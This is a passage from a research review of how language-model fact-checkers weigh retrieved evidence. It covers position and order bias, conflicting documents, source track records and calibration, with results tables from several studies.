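*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) popularised the test for buried evidence. It used 2,655 Google queries with answers in Wikipedia. Each prompt contained 10, 20 or 30 passages. One contained the answer, and the rest were the closest matches without it that a search system could find. Accuracy tended to follow a U-shaped curve, highest when the answer came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when given only the right passage and 56.1% when given no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the worst positions, it did worse than with no passages at all. Versions of the tested models built to accept longer prompts had almost identical curves.

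*Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* applies the test to claims. The team joined all the evidence sentences for a claim into one block and inserted it at 11 evenly spaced depths in unrelated text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. The prompts were about 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens long, and five open models judged each claim as supported or refuted. The table shows accuracy on 4,000 claims, half supported and half refuted, from FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER. Each range gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the four prompt lengths.

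| Model | Claim only | Evidence, no filler | Evidence at the start | 10% in | 50% in | 90% in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 76% | 56–70% | 50–57% | 46–53% | 48–59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62% | 82% | 69–75% | 52–65% | 52–63% | 54–65% |
| Qwen3 8B | 61% | 81% | 79–80% | 57–72% | 55–69% | 53–65% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62% | 82% | 83–84% | 81–82% | 71–83% | 71–82% |
| Qwen3 32B | 64% | 82% | 80–84% | 74–83% | 76–83% | 78–83% |

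For the three small models, the accuracy curve looks more like a sharp drop than a U. Most of the loss came when the evidence moved just a tenth of the way into the prompt. Accuracy recovered to 55–67% for Llama 3.1 8B and 67–76% for Qwen2.5 7B when the evidence was at the very end. With the evidence halfway down, Llama 3.1 8B did no better than chance, and worse than with no evidence.

Average accuracy generally fell as prompts got longer, although both Qwen3 models did worst at 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000. The larger models' accuracy varied less with prompt length. Size can't be the whole reason, because Qwen3 32B varied less than Llama 3.1 70B, which has more than twice as many parameters.

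The effect of position also varied by dataset. On HOVER, whose claims require combining several facts, even unburied evidence added only 1 to 10 points, so there was little gain to lose. Position had the largest effect on ClimateFEVER, a set of 907 claims about climate. With the evidence 80% of the way through the prompt, Qwen3 8B scored 33–47%, compared with 79% from the claim alone, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 44–65%, compared with 83%. Scores well below 50% on a two-way verdict suggest that the models favoured one verdict rather than guessing at random.

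### Why the effect shrinks in ordinary search results

An article about llamas cannot mislead a model about the climate. Real search results can, because they contain passages on the right subject that lack the answer. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, measured how distracting such a passage is. They told a model to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if a passage did not answer the question, and calculated

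DE(p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

where q is the question and p the irrelevant passage. The value is the probability that the model answers anyway. Cuconasu and colleagues called a passage a hard distractor if it scored above 0.8 and a weak one if it scored below 0.2. For more than 60% of questions, the top ten results from a dense retriever included at least one hard distractor.

They then gave Qwen2.5 7B five passages, one of which had the answer. The table shows its accuracy for each position of that passage.

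| Other four passages | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weak distractors | 80.8% | 79.0% | 79.2% | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Hard distractor in 3rd place | 75.1% | 73.8% | – | 72.4% | 76.7% |
| Hard distractor in 5th place | 72.9% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 73.2% | – |

Moving the right passage changed accuracy by less than 5 points, while adding one hard distractor lowered it by 5 to 8 points. The distractor also had more influence at the beginning or end of the prompt, where the chance that it drew an answer was 36–44%, than in the middle, where it was 28–34%.

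In the realistic test, four models received the top five results from an ordinary search. The team arranged these results in five ways, including best first, best last, in random order, and with the best results in the positions the model favoured. No arrangement differed significantly from random order. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, scored between 74.3% and 75.5% across the arrangements.

A real position effect can nearly vanish when its gains and losses offset each other. Suppose a model is 10 percentage points more likely to follow whichever passage comes first. If that passage is right for half of all questions and misleading for 40%, the effect adds 5 points to accuracy and subtracts 4. In the llama experiment, no passage could cause such a loss, so the whole effect was visible. Its prompts were also far longer than five short passages. Both results can therefore be correct, and the practical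 risk for a verifier depends on how much irrelevant text its prompts contain.

Average accuracy also misses some of the effect of position, because an arrangement that corrects ten answers and spoils ten others changes 20 answers but leaves the average the same. Cuconasu and colleagues tested short factual questions and left fact verification for later work.

### Longer prompts and other architectures

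The U-shaped curve does not hold at every length. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, measured prompts as a share of each model's context window, the most text it can accept. They hid short facts at the beginning, middle or end of filler text and tested six open models with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. They defined

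primacy = accuracy at the start − accuracy in the middle
recency = accuracy at the end − accuracy in the middle

The dip in the middle was strongest in prompts that filled up to half of the window. Beyond that, the advantage of the beginning faded, and in the retrieval questions accuracy was lower at the beginning than in the middle. The end kept its advantage, so accuracy came to depend on how close the fact was to the end. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed. *HELMET* (2024), a test suite with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, reports that models generally favored text near the end and often used the middle better than the start. The 16,000-token prompts in the fact-checking experiment filled about an eighth of Llama 3.1's window, well inside the range where the U-shaped pattern appears.

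Veseli and colleagues also paired each question that required reasoning with one that only required finding the relevant fact. When a model had found the fact, position affected its reasoning much less, and for some models hardly at all. Position therefore seems to affect mostly whether a model finds the evidence, rather than how well it reasons about it.

Most language models are Transformers, in which each token can draw directly on earlier ones. State-space models such as Mamba instead carry forward a running summary of what they have read. *Mixing Matters* (Behera, Solanki and Anand, 2026) compared a Transformer with two state-space models of similar size trained on the same text. Each model answered 800 questions, with ten documents per question, one of them correct. The Transformer was 5.2 points more accurate when the correct document came at the start than in the middle. The state-space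 models had no such advantage (−0.1 and −1.8 points). All three models were more accurate, by 7.5 to 10.5 points, when the correct document came at the end than in the middle.

The prompt's layout mattered as much as the model's architecture. When Behera and colleagues put the question both before and after the documents, a state-space model gained a 10.3-point advantage for material at the beginning. A different template cut the Transformer's advantage for the beginning from 7.0 points to 0.5. The models were small and had little or no training as assistants, and the researchers describe their results as exploratory.

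### Two documents that disagree

The swap test is more relevant to a verifier that has conflicting evidence. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, ran it on 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one web page that supports the correct answer and one that contradicts it. For a question about vaping, one page says that it may cause "popcorn lung" and the other says that it is harmless. The table shows the accuracy of six open models with both pages in each order.

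| Model | No pages | Correct page first | Incorrect page first | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.3% | 70.5% | 61.5% | 9.0 |
| Meditron3 8B | 83.4% | 78.5% | 71.3% | 7.2 |
| Phi-4 | 81.8% | 84.7% | 65.3% | 19.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.3% | 86.6% | 72.9% | 13.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.5% | 91.1% | 75.9% | 15.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 87.2% | 83.6% | 81.5% | 2.1 |
| Average | 82.4% | 82.5% | 71.4% | 11.1 |

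All six models favoured the first page. Even with the helpful order, average accuracy was no higher than with no pages, and the other order lowered it by 11 points.

Swapping the order of the pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. Qwen3.5 9B's accuracy moved by only 2.1 points even though at least 11.4% of its answers changed, because most of the changes cancelled out. The models' confidence was a poor guide to whether their evidence conflicted. When Han and colleagues took a prompt with only the incorrect page and added the correct one before it, four of the models became more certain. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" without reasoning first.

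Other tests also found that order matters, but they differ on which position has more influence. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that models anchor on early evidence when documents conflict. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), where a written statement conflicts with numerical data, models tended to follow whichever came later. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found that Gemma 4 favoured the first document in all ten conditions tested. However, trivial changes of wording, such as replacing "is the system" with "represents our system", made the strength of that preference vary from 0.17 to 0.88 nats. An order preference measured with one prompt template is therefore a poor guide to how the model will behave with another.

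Reasoning models seem to be less sensitive to the order of evidence. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on conflicts between ordinary text and triples, which are facts in the form "Richard Nixon – place of death – New York City". The prompt warned that the evidence might conflict. The table shows, for seven of the models, how many percentage points the share of fully correct answers changed when the correct evidence came first instead of second.

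| Model | Triples misleading | Text misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | +8.7 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.7 | −9.5 |
| GPT-4o | +10.5 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.8 | +0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −3.7 | −7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | −2.6 | −4.5 |
| o3-mini | +0.2 | +0.9 |

The absolute gap averaged about 5 points for the nine general models and 2 for the three reasoning models. The two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 make the closest comparison, and the reasoning version was less sensitive in both columns. But GPT-5.1, which Zhao and colleagues count as a general model, was about as steady as o3-mini on this measure, and three reasoning models are too few to establish that reasoning models are generally less sensitive.

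A model can still be wrong even if the order of the evidence doesn't affect its answers. Misleading triples cut o3-mini's share of fully correct answers from 86.9% to 38.0%, whatever order they came in.

### Proposed causes

One cause of position bias is the way Transformers process text. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's representation. Most language models use causal attention, which limits this information to the token itself and the tokens before it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that this restriction favours early tokens, and that the effect grows as layers are added.

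Three tokens are enough to show why. Suppose each divides its attention equally among the tokens it can see. After one layer, the third token is made up of one third of each. After two layers, it is 61% first token, 28% second and 11% third, because the first token also reaches it through the representations of the other two. Wu and colleagues' general result is that after t layers the share of the token in position j, for any j after the first, is at most

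C · (1 − (j − 1)ε)^t

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is less than 1, so with enough layers every share except the first token's shrinks towards zero.

Real models do use tokens after the first. The proof omits residual connections, which carry each token's own representation forward alongside the mixture. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, include them and find that the collapse is no longer inevitable and that a realistic number of layers often produces a U shape. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues that Transformers have this U shape before any training and that standard training does not remove it. In its account, causal attention favours the start and residual connections favour the last token.

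Some forms of position encoding, the method by which a model represents word order, lower the attention between two tokens in proportion to the distance between them. This favors the last document, which is closest to the question because the question usually follows the documents. Wu and colleagues show that this effect competes with the early-token advantage across layers. Their mathematics is sound under its assumptions, but it describes how much each position can influence the output and can't be used to predict which of two health pages the model's answer will follow.

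Training may also contribute. A different paper with the same main title, *Lost in the Middle* (2025), links the end advantage to how often training tasks require recent information. Its evidence on the beginning advantage is more direct and comes from training two networks on the same list-recall task. An older recurrent network, which works from left to right, strongly favoured the start of the list, while T5, which reads its input in both directions, did not. Liu and colleagues had also found that models of T5's type were fairly insensitive to position within the lengths they were trained on.

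The recurrent network complicates the explanation from causal attention, because it favoured the beginning without having a Transformer's causal attention. Behera and colleagues' state-space models also read from left to right, but they favoured the beginning only when the question appeared twice. The curve did not detectably differ between state-space models trained on two different collections of text. Architecture probably creates a tendency that the task and the prompt then strengthen or cancel.

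### Retrievers learn position from their data

Dense retrievers tend to rank a page lower when the relevant sentence comes late in the document, so a correction in the last paragraph of an article may never reach the verifier. Researchers have directly tested the role of training data in this bias.

For *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) had GPT-4o mini write search queries that only the beginning, middle or end of a Wikipedia article could answer. They kept a query only if three other models all matched it to the intended part by a clear margin. They then trained eight models as retrievers, four times each, using a different training set each time. Three of the sets each contained queries about only one part of the article, and the fourth contained equal numbers of queries about all three parts. Each set had about 41,000 examples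 and the same mix of document lengths.

In all eight models, the retriever favoured the part of the document that its training had emphasised. This happened even though some of the models leaned towards the end before training and others mildly towards the beginning. The team measured sensitivity as

PSI = 1 − (lowest score / highest score)

where the scores measure ranking quality for answers in different parts of a document. A value of 0 means that position makes no difference. Training on beginning queries gave GPT-2 Medium a PSI of 0.592, and balanced training gave it 0.080. Across models, Yu and colleagues put the reduction from balanced training at 56% to 87%, with average ranking quality that stayed competitive.

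This experiment is stronger evidence than a comparison of finished retrievers, because only the position of the answers differed between training sets. It also points to a likely source of the problem in MS MARCO, the Bing dataset used to train many retrievers, where relevant passages cluster near the beginning of documents. The experiment does not show that language models learn their preference for the first document in the same way.

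### Reordering, shuffling and averaging

Reordering evidence helps only if the system can identify which passage should go in the better position. In Han and colleagues' test, this requires identifying the correct page, which is the verifier's task in the first place. A system could order passages by search ranking instead, but Cuconasu and colleagues found that this works no better than a random order, because misleading passages also rank highly.

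Shuffling the pages prevents any website from regularly benefiting from its place in the prompt, but it does not make individual verdicts more reliable. In Han and colleagues' test, a random order would give an average accuracy of about 77%, halfway between the results for the two orders and below the 82.4% that the models reached without any pages. Shuffling also makes the verdict on the same claim vary from one run to the next.

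A verifier could deal with the instability more directly by running every pair in both orders, as Wan and colleagues and Schuster and colleagues did to keep position out of their measurements. Order did not decide the verdict if both runs agree. When they differ, the system can average the probabilities or return "not enough evidence". On the health questions, returning "not enough evidence" would withhold a verdict in 11% to 25% of cases, depending on the model. It would not catch claims on which the model follows the wrong page in both orders.

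Testing every order takes 120 prompts for five passages and more than 3.6 million for ten. Rotating the list instead puts each of five passages in every position once with only five prompts, although each passage keeps mostly the same neighbours.

Training can make models less likely to miss evidence buried in a long prompt. *Never Lost in the Middle* (2023) trained models on examples that placed the relevant passages in varied positions among related but unhelpful ones. Accuracy improved substantially on questions over several documents, but less on other tasks with long prompts. A model trained this way may find a passage anywhere in the prompt but still favor the first of two conflicting passages, so it would also need the swap test.

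## Recognising a reliable source and acting on it

A verifier may give an unreliable source too much weight because it fails to recognise that the source is unreliable, or because it recognises this and gives the same answer anyway. Better information about sources would help in the first case but might not in the second.

Schuster and colleagues found that models' stated preferences between types of source often differ from their choices, but the study's invented sources had no track record. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave each source a track record, then tested separately whether models could identify the more reliable source and whether a source's record affected their answers.

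### One swap, two requests

The team wrote 500 fictional scenarios about simple facts, such as where an object is or who has it. Each prompt showed whether eight earlier reports by each source had matched a trusted record. A good source had been right seven times and a poor one four times.

In one scenario, a trusted record gives a reference binder's location at 10:00, and two observers then disagree about where it was at 12:00. For example, observer O1 reports the upper cabinet and observer O2 the lower one. The model receives two questions in separate conversations: which observer has been right more often, and which location the evidence better supports at 14:00. Because the conversations are separate, naming the better observer cannot remind the model to use that information when it chooses a location.

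The team then swapped the two track records and left everything else unchanged. They measured the effect as

Δ = P(B | LH) − P(B | HL)

where B is the answer that O2 supports, here the lower cabinet. In HL, O1 has the better record, and in LH, O2 has it. If a model chose O2's answer in 40% of scenarios under HL and 73% under LH, the swap effect would be 33 points.

The table shows results on the 300 most closely matched scenarios for the eight models that nearly always identified the better source. It also shows how often they recognised that two sources with identical records were equally good, which the paper does not report for Kimi-K2.6.

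| Model | Identified better source | Recognised a tie, 7 of 8 each | Recognised a tie, 4 of 8 each | Swap effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 100.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | – | – | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 31.7% | 49.7% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 4.3% | 83.0% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 99.7% | 0.0% | 49.3% | 4.0 |
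| Qwen3.5 27B | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.5% | 0.3% | 3.0% | 0.0 |

GPT-6 Sol always chose the answer of the observer with the better record. Qwen3.8 27B identified that observer almost as reliably, but the swap had no effect on its choices. Several of the other five models, all smaller, often failed to identify the better source or to answer in the required format. Qwen3.5 4B identified the better source only 19% of the time, which may well explain its small swap effect of 8.6 points.

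Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models in the table can recognise a cue without using it. When they kept only the scenarios in which Qwen3.5 27B had identified the better source under both HL and LH, its swap effect was still 0.7 points. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from interventions inside the network, finding that a model can represent a distinction without it influencing the model's decision.

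The results for ties complicate this conclusion. Grok 4.3 and GPT-6 Sol recognised nearly all ties and had large swap effects, while the models with small effects missed many or all of them. The models with small effects may therefore understand the records less precisely than their near-perfect scores suggest. They may also work out the records only when asked about them. In a separate test, adding each source's exact count of correct reports to the prompt raised the swap effect from 0.3 to 21.7 points for Qwen3.5 27B and from 4.7 to 23.0 for Qwen3.6 27B, but it stayed at zero for Qwen3.8 27B.

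Differences in settings may also have widened the gap between models. The Qwen models had to answer without reasoning first, while the commercial models ran on their providers' own settings, which may have allowed some reasoning.

### Why a small swap effect can be reasonable

The question about the binder has no single right answer, so a small swap effect is not necessarily an error. Suppose the trusted record put the binder in the upper cabinet at 10:00, and a model estimates a 90% chance that nobody has moved it since, which gives odds of 9 to 1 for the upper cabinet. With only two options, a report from an observer who is right seven times in eight multiplies the odds of the reported answer by 7, while one from an observer who is right half the time leaves them unchanged.

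If O1 has the better record, the odds for the upper cabinet rise to 63 to 1, a probability of 98%. If O2 has it, they fall to 9 to 7, or 56%. The upper cabinet is the better answer in both cases, so the model's swap effect would be zero even if it used the track records correctly and its confidence dropped from 98% to 56%.

The records call for caution for other reasons too. Eight reports per source is a small sample. If 11 of 16 reports are correct, chance alone would split them between the two sources 7 to 4 or more unevenly about 28% of the time. In the swap test, the evidence behind each report also identified the object only partially. A photograph might show just the first part of the binder's tag, so the observer could have seen a different binder.

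A large effect can also be reasonable, if the model assumes that the binder's location at 10:00 is weak evidence of its location at 14:00. The swap effect is therefore not a sound basis for ranking models. When Zhang and colleagues added a trusted record of the location at 14:00, which settled the question, each of the eight models in the table chose correctly at least 96.8% of the time.

### Track records compared with other cues

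Ignoring a source's track record is harder to defend if something irrelevant changes the model's answer instead. Zhang and colleagues measured the effects of four other cues in the same way, as the change in how often a model chose a given answer.

| Model | Evidence quality | Independence | Event time | Text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 4.8 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 7.1 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
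| Grok 4.3 | 12.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.7 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 70.2 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 1.4 | 5.2 | 69.5 | −28.1 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 2.5 | 8.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 44.2 | −8.2 |

Evidence quality, meaning whether an identifier such as the binder's tag was complete or partial, had little effect on any of these models.

It is clearer how a model should respond to event time than to a track record. If a trusted record covers 10:00, a report about 08:00 is out of date, while a report about 12:00 may describe a later move. Text order should not matter, since it only determines whether the report or the trusted record comes first in the prompt. Qwen3.5 27B responded almost as strongly to text order as to event time and hardly at all to track records, which is difficult to justify. GPT-5.4's average text-order effect was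 −13.8 points, where a negative value means that the model favoured whichever came last. Text order changed its choices by only 1.7 points when the report concerned 08:00, but by 26.0 when it concerned 12:00.

Two reports are independent if they come from separate original records. A further test added one feature at a time. When one messenger repeated a report, GPT-5.4 chose that report's answer 2.7 points more often. Having a second messenger pass on the same record added 1.3 points, whereas having the second messenger pass on an independent record added 75.0. For Qwen3.5 27B, the three increases were 2.0, 5.7 and 58.7 points. Claude Opus 4.7 distinguished less sharply between copies and new evidence, with increases of 17.3, 9.7 and 27.0 points.

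Schuster and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with a second copy of a table mattering far more than a second source. The prompts probably explain much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues stated which original record each message came from, so the models did not have to work out that two reports shared an origin. Web pages that copy a press release rarely make their origin clear. The results suggest that some models can discount copies when the prompt states where they came from.

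The size of these effects also depends on the other evidence in the prompt. Independence changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 0.7 points in the main comparison but by 42.3 points in the test with messengers. In the main comparison, replacing two poor sources with two good ones changed its choices by 94.3 points, so independence could have little further effect.

### Restating the facts and adding a principle

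Zhang and colleagues next tested whether they could make three Qwen models use track records more by adding text just before the question in all 500 scenarios. One version used irrelevant text, as a control for length. Another restated the relevant facts in prose, and a third set out the same facts as a structured record, organised by source and evidence. The last version combined the structured record with a general principle, which was to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and the time of events, and not to let text order alone decide the answer. The table shows the swap effect in points.

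| Text added before the question | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.5 27B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Structured record | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Structured record and principle | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts made the two 27B models use track records more. The structured layout made no clear further difference. The principle then added 39.2 points for Qwen3.5 27B and 47.2 for Qwen3.6 27B.

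The 9B model's swap effect stayed close to zero throughout, but the effect of an independent second record rose from 36.2 points with the structured record alone to 58.2 with the principle. The same instruction can therefore change the use of different cues in different models.

Adding text, even irrelevant text, also changed the effect of text order. With irrelevant text, the effect fell from 41.8 to 16.0 points for Qwen3.5 27B and from 26.7 to 11.7 for Qwen3.6 27B, but rose from 16.7 to 34.9 for the 9B model. Restating the facts in prose reduced the effect further in the 27B models, to 6.6 points for Qwen3.5 and 3.3 for Qwen3.6.

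These results show that prompts can change how much weight a model gives to a track record, but not that the new weight is better. The principle tells models to consider past reliability, so a larger swap effect partly measures how closely they follow the instruction. One drawback of the principle was that Qwen3.5 27B's response to event time fell by 11.8 points. The team did not test the principle without the structured record, so its effect on an ordinary prompt is unknown. Restating the facts also moved them next to the question, and the irrelevant text does not control for that change of position. All three models kept perfect accuracy when a trusted record settled the question, but those cases were already easy for them.

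### Measuring a change in confidence

The binder example showed that a model can become much less confident without changing its answer. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, measure the change in confidence directly. Their weight of evidence is the change in the log-odds of a hypothesis:

w = 10 · log₁₀( [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] )

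Here p₀ and p₁ are the model's probabilities before and after it receives a piece of evidence, and the unit is the deciban. Moving from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds by 4, which is about 6 decibans. Moving from 90% to 97.3% also multiplies them by 4, so it has the same weight despite the smaller change in probability. In the binder example, swapping the track records shifts the odds by about 17 decibans but leaves the answer unchanged.

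A log-odds measure can also show whether a model responds by the right amount to a source's reliability. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave two small models, Qwen3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, exam questions with four options and a hint from a predictor of stated accuracy r. If the predictor's errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, the correct shift towards its answer is

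10 · log₁₀( 3r / (1 − r) )

in decibans. The shift is zero at 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, and negative below that. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should therefore increase the shift by 25.6 decibans. It increased by only 6.3 for Qwen and 1.7 for Gemma. Both models even moved towards the answer of a predictor with a stated accuracy of zero, which they should have ruled out.

The models could move away from an answer when told outright that it was wrong. A hint that the answer was not X lowered the odds of X by 13.5 decibans for Qwen and 6.5 for Gemma. Both models wrote out their reasoning before answering, so reasoning first does not guarantee that a model will use a reliability figure properly. But both are very small, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether larger models behave the same way.

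Larger models differ in how much they respond to a source's stated reliability. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) describes a misleading source as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. As the stated figure rose from 20% to 90%, Gemma's rate of adopting the source's wrong answer rose from 1.3% to 58.6%, and Claude's from 2.6% to 20.3%. GPT-5.4 changed comparatively little, much as it did when Zhang and colleagues swapped track records. Following a source described as 90% reliable may be sensible, so these rates measure responsiveness to the stated figure rather than error.

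### Weighing experimental results

Igoe and colleagues studied the content of evidence rather than its source's record. They built 96,000 training hypotheses from published data on how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to grow, and which genetic variants are associated with which traits. A hypothesis might state that a certain drug raises the activity of a certain gene in one type of cell. Half the hypotheses were true by the benchmark's criteria. For each one, the team withheld the experiment that tested it and showed the model up to 16 other results. They added these one at a time and recorded the probability the model gave the hypothesis at each stage. Biologists had ranked the kinds of evidence by relevance, from results for the same drug in other cells down to unrelated results.

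Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 assigned the true one a higher probability about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so about 74% of the time. But their probabilities were too low overall. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, was 0.277 for Claude and 0.288 for GPT-5.6 Sol, worse than the 0.250 that a model would get by always answering 50%. The models did not know that half of the hypotheses were true, and telling them to start from 50% helped somewhat. The weight of evidence avoids this problem because it measures the change from the model's starting probability.

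On average, every model correctly rated a hypothesis as more likely after supporting results and less likely after refuting ones. The main weakness was that the changes were too large. The team compared how much a model's rating changed with how much the odds of the hypothesis being true actually differed after such a change. The slope of this comparison, β, is 1 if the changes are the right size and below 1 if they are too large. The open model Qwen3 30B, answering without reasoning, had a β of 0.13, so its changes were about eight times too large. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also made changes that were too large, but by a smaller factor.

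Some of this apparent overreaction is noise, because random variation in a model's stated probabilities lowers β. But noise can't explain all of it, because one version of Qwen3 that the team trained as a classifier always gives the same output for the same input, and its β was still only 0.41.

Rewarding Qwen3 for probabilities with a low Brier score improved the size of its changes, raising β from 0.13 to 0.89 for the version that answers without reasoning. This version also followed the biologists' ranking of relevance more closely than the other trained versions did, though the correlation was modest, from 0.18 to 0.37 depending on the field. The classifier had the best Brier score, 0.177, but it was worse at sizing its changes and more influenced by the evidence that came first. A verifier whose verdicts are accurate overall may therefore still weigh individual documents badly.

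The trained models also learned less about the subject than these scores suggest. When the team trained the classifier on two fields and tested it on the third, it kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration (how well its probabilities matched actual frequencies) but almost none of the improvement in separating true hypotheses from false ones. The calibration improvement may have carried over only because half of the hypotheses in each field were true.

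A final test revealed another gap between having information and using it. Models had to choose which experiment's result to reveal next. When Igoe and colleagues asked the trained non-reasoning version to choose directly, it did no better than the untrained models. They then used the classifier's probabilities to calculate how much each experiment was expected to reduce uncertainty, and chose the one with the highest value. The first experiment chosen this way reduced uncertainty by 0.155 bits, compared with at most 0.062 for any model that chose directly. The comparison somewhat favours the calculation, because the team also used the classifier to measure the reduction.

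## Are these cues shortcuts in the same sense as the old word patterns?

Tal Schuster and colleagues tested fine-tuned verifiers on claim-evidence pairs in which "did not" no longer predicted the label, and the verifiers still treated the phrase as a sign of "refuted". We can check whether the cues in evidence are shortcuts too by asking whether a cue predicts correctness in ordinary data, whether it is relevant to correctness, and whether models keep following it when it no longer predicts correctness.

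| Cue | Predicts correctness in ordinary data? | Bears on correctness? | Do models follow it when the link breaks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation in a FEVER claim | Yes | No | Fine-tuned verifiers do |
| Overlap with the question | Yes among all search results, unknown between two pages on the subject | Shows that a page is on the subject, not that it is right | Models from 2023 do |
| Length, tone and references | Unknown | Real references can | Graders often do, models answering from documents seldom do |
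| Source label | Probably | Yes, if it is genuine | Some models do |
| The phrase "verified source" | Unknown | Barely, since anyone can write it | Seven of eight models do |
| Verbatim repetition | Unknown | No | All 13 models tested do |
| Order of two opposing pages | No, if the order is arbitrary | No | All six models tested do |

A fair test of the last column has to give the model another way to reach the correct verdict. In the symmetric FEVER pairs, the evidence gave the answer, so a verifier that followed "did not" had ignored evidence it could have used. A forged newspaper article that nothing else in the prompt contradicts could fool a careful person too, so a model's believing it wouldn't show that the model had used a shortcut.

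Position is a bias rather than a shortcut in the strict sense, because favouring the first of two pages in arbitrary order doesn't work even on familiar data. An experimenter can expose this bias on an ordinary test set by swapping the pages. Position is slightly more like a shortcut if the system lists passages by search rank, since the first passage may then be more likely to contain the answer. But the model would be using position only as a stand-in for the ranking.

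Repeating a text verbatim doesn't affect whether it is correct, because the copy is right exactly when the original is. On the web, copied text might still be more likely to be correct if editors reprint accurate stories more often than inaccurate ones, or less likely if they prefer sensational ones. Jakob Schuster and colleagues' experiment fairly tests whether models discount copies, because some prompts named the same account above both tables, which gave the models all the information they needed to ignore the second.

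The phrase "verified source" is the cue most like FEVER's negations, because it is a fixed string of words that doesn't show anyone checked the source. A newspaper's name can indicate accuracy, since a publisher that checks its stories makes fewer mistakes.

### When following a source is reasonable

Suppose two sources disagree about a yes-or-no claim, and a verifier has no prior reason to favour either answer. One source is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and their errors are independent. The better source is right and the weaker one wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The reverse has probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Since the sources disagree, one of these two things must have happened, so the probability that the better source is right is

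0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06) ≈ 86%

A verifier that ignored the sources' names and had nothing else to go on would be right only half the time.

Now suppose that 30% of the documents bearing the better source's name are forged and false. A document with that name is then right 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of the time, and the probability falls to

(0.63 × 0.4) / (0.63 × 0.4 + 0.37 × 0.6) ≈ 53%

If 30% of the documents carrying the name were forged, a verifier that still assumed 90% reliability would be 86% confident in a verdict that was right 53% of the time. The change in the data would have turned its rule into a shortcut without any change to the model. If a third were forged, the name would be no better evidence than the weaker source's, and above that the verifier should prefer the weaker source. The 30% is also an average, so if forgers concentrated on a single claim, every labelled document on that claim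 could be false.

Trusting a source is therefore reasonable as long as the model trusts it less when it becomes less reliable. Some models make this adjustment when the prompt states the source's reliability or gives its track record, while others barely respond. A real newspaper's name comes with no record of how many copies are forged, and it is unclear whether even the more responsive models would detect that a familiar name had become unreliable.

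### Are the new cues replacing the old ones?

Word patterns in the claim have persisted as language models take over from fine-tuned verifiers, so cues in the evidence are not replacing them. The evidence cues also predate this shift.

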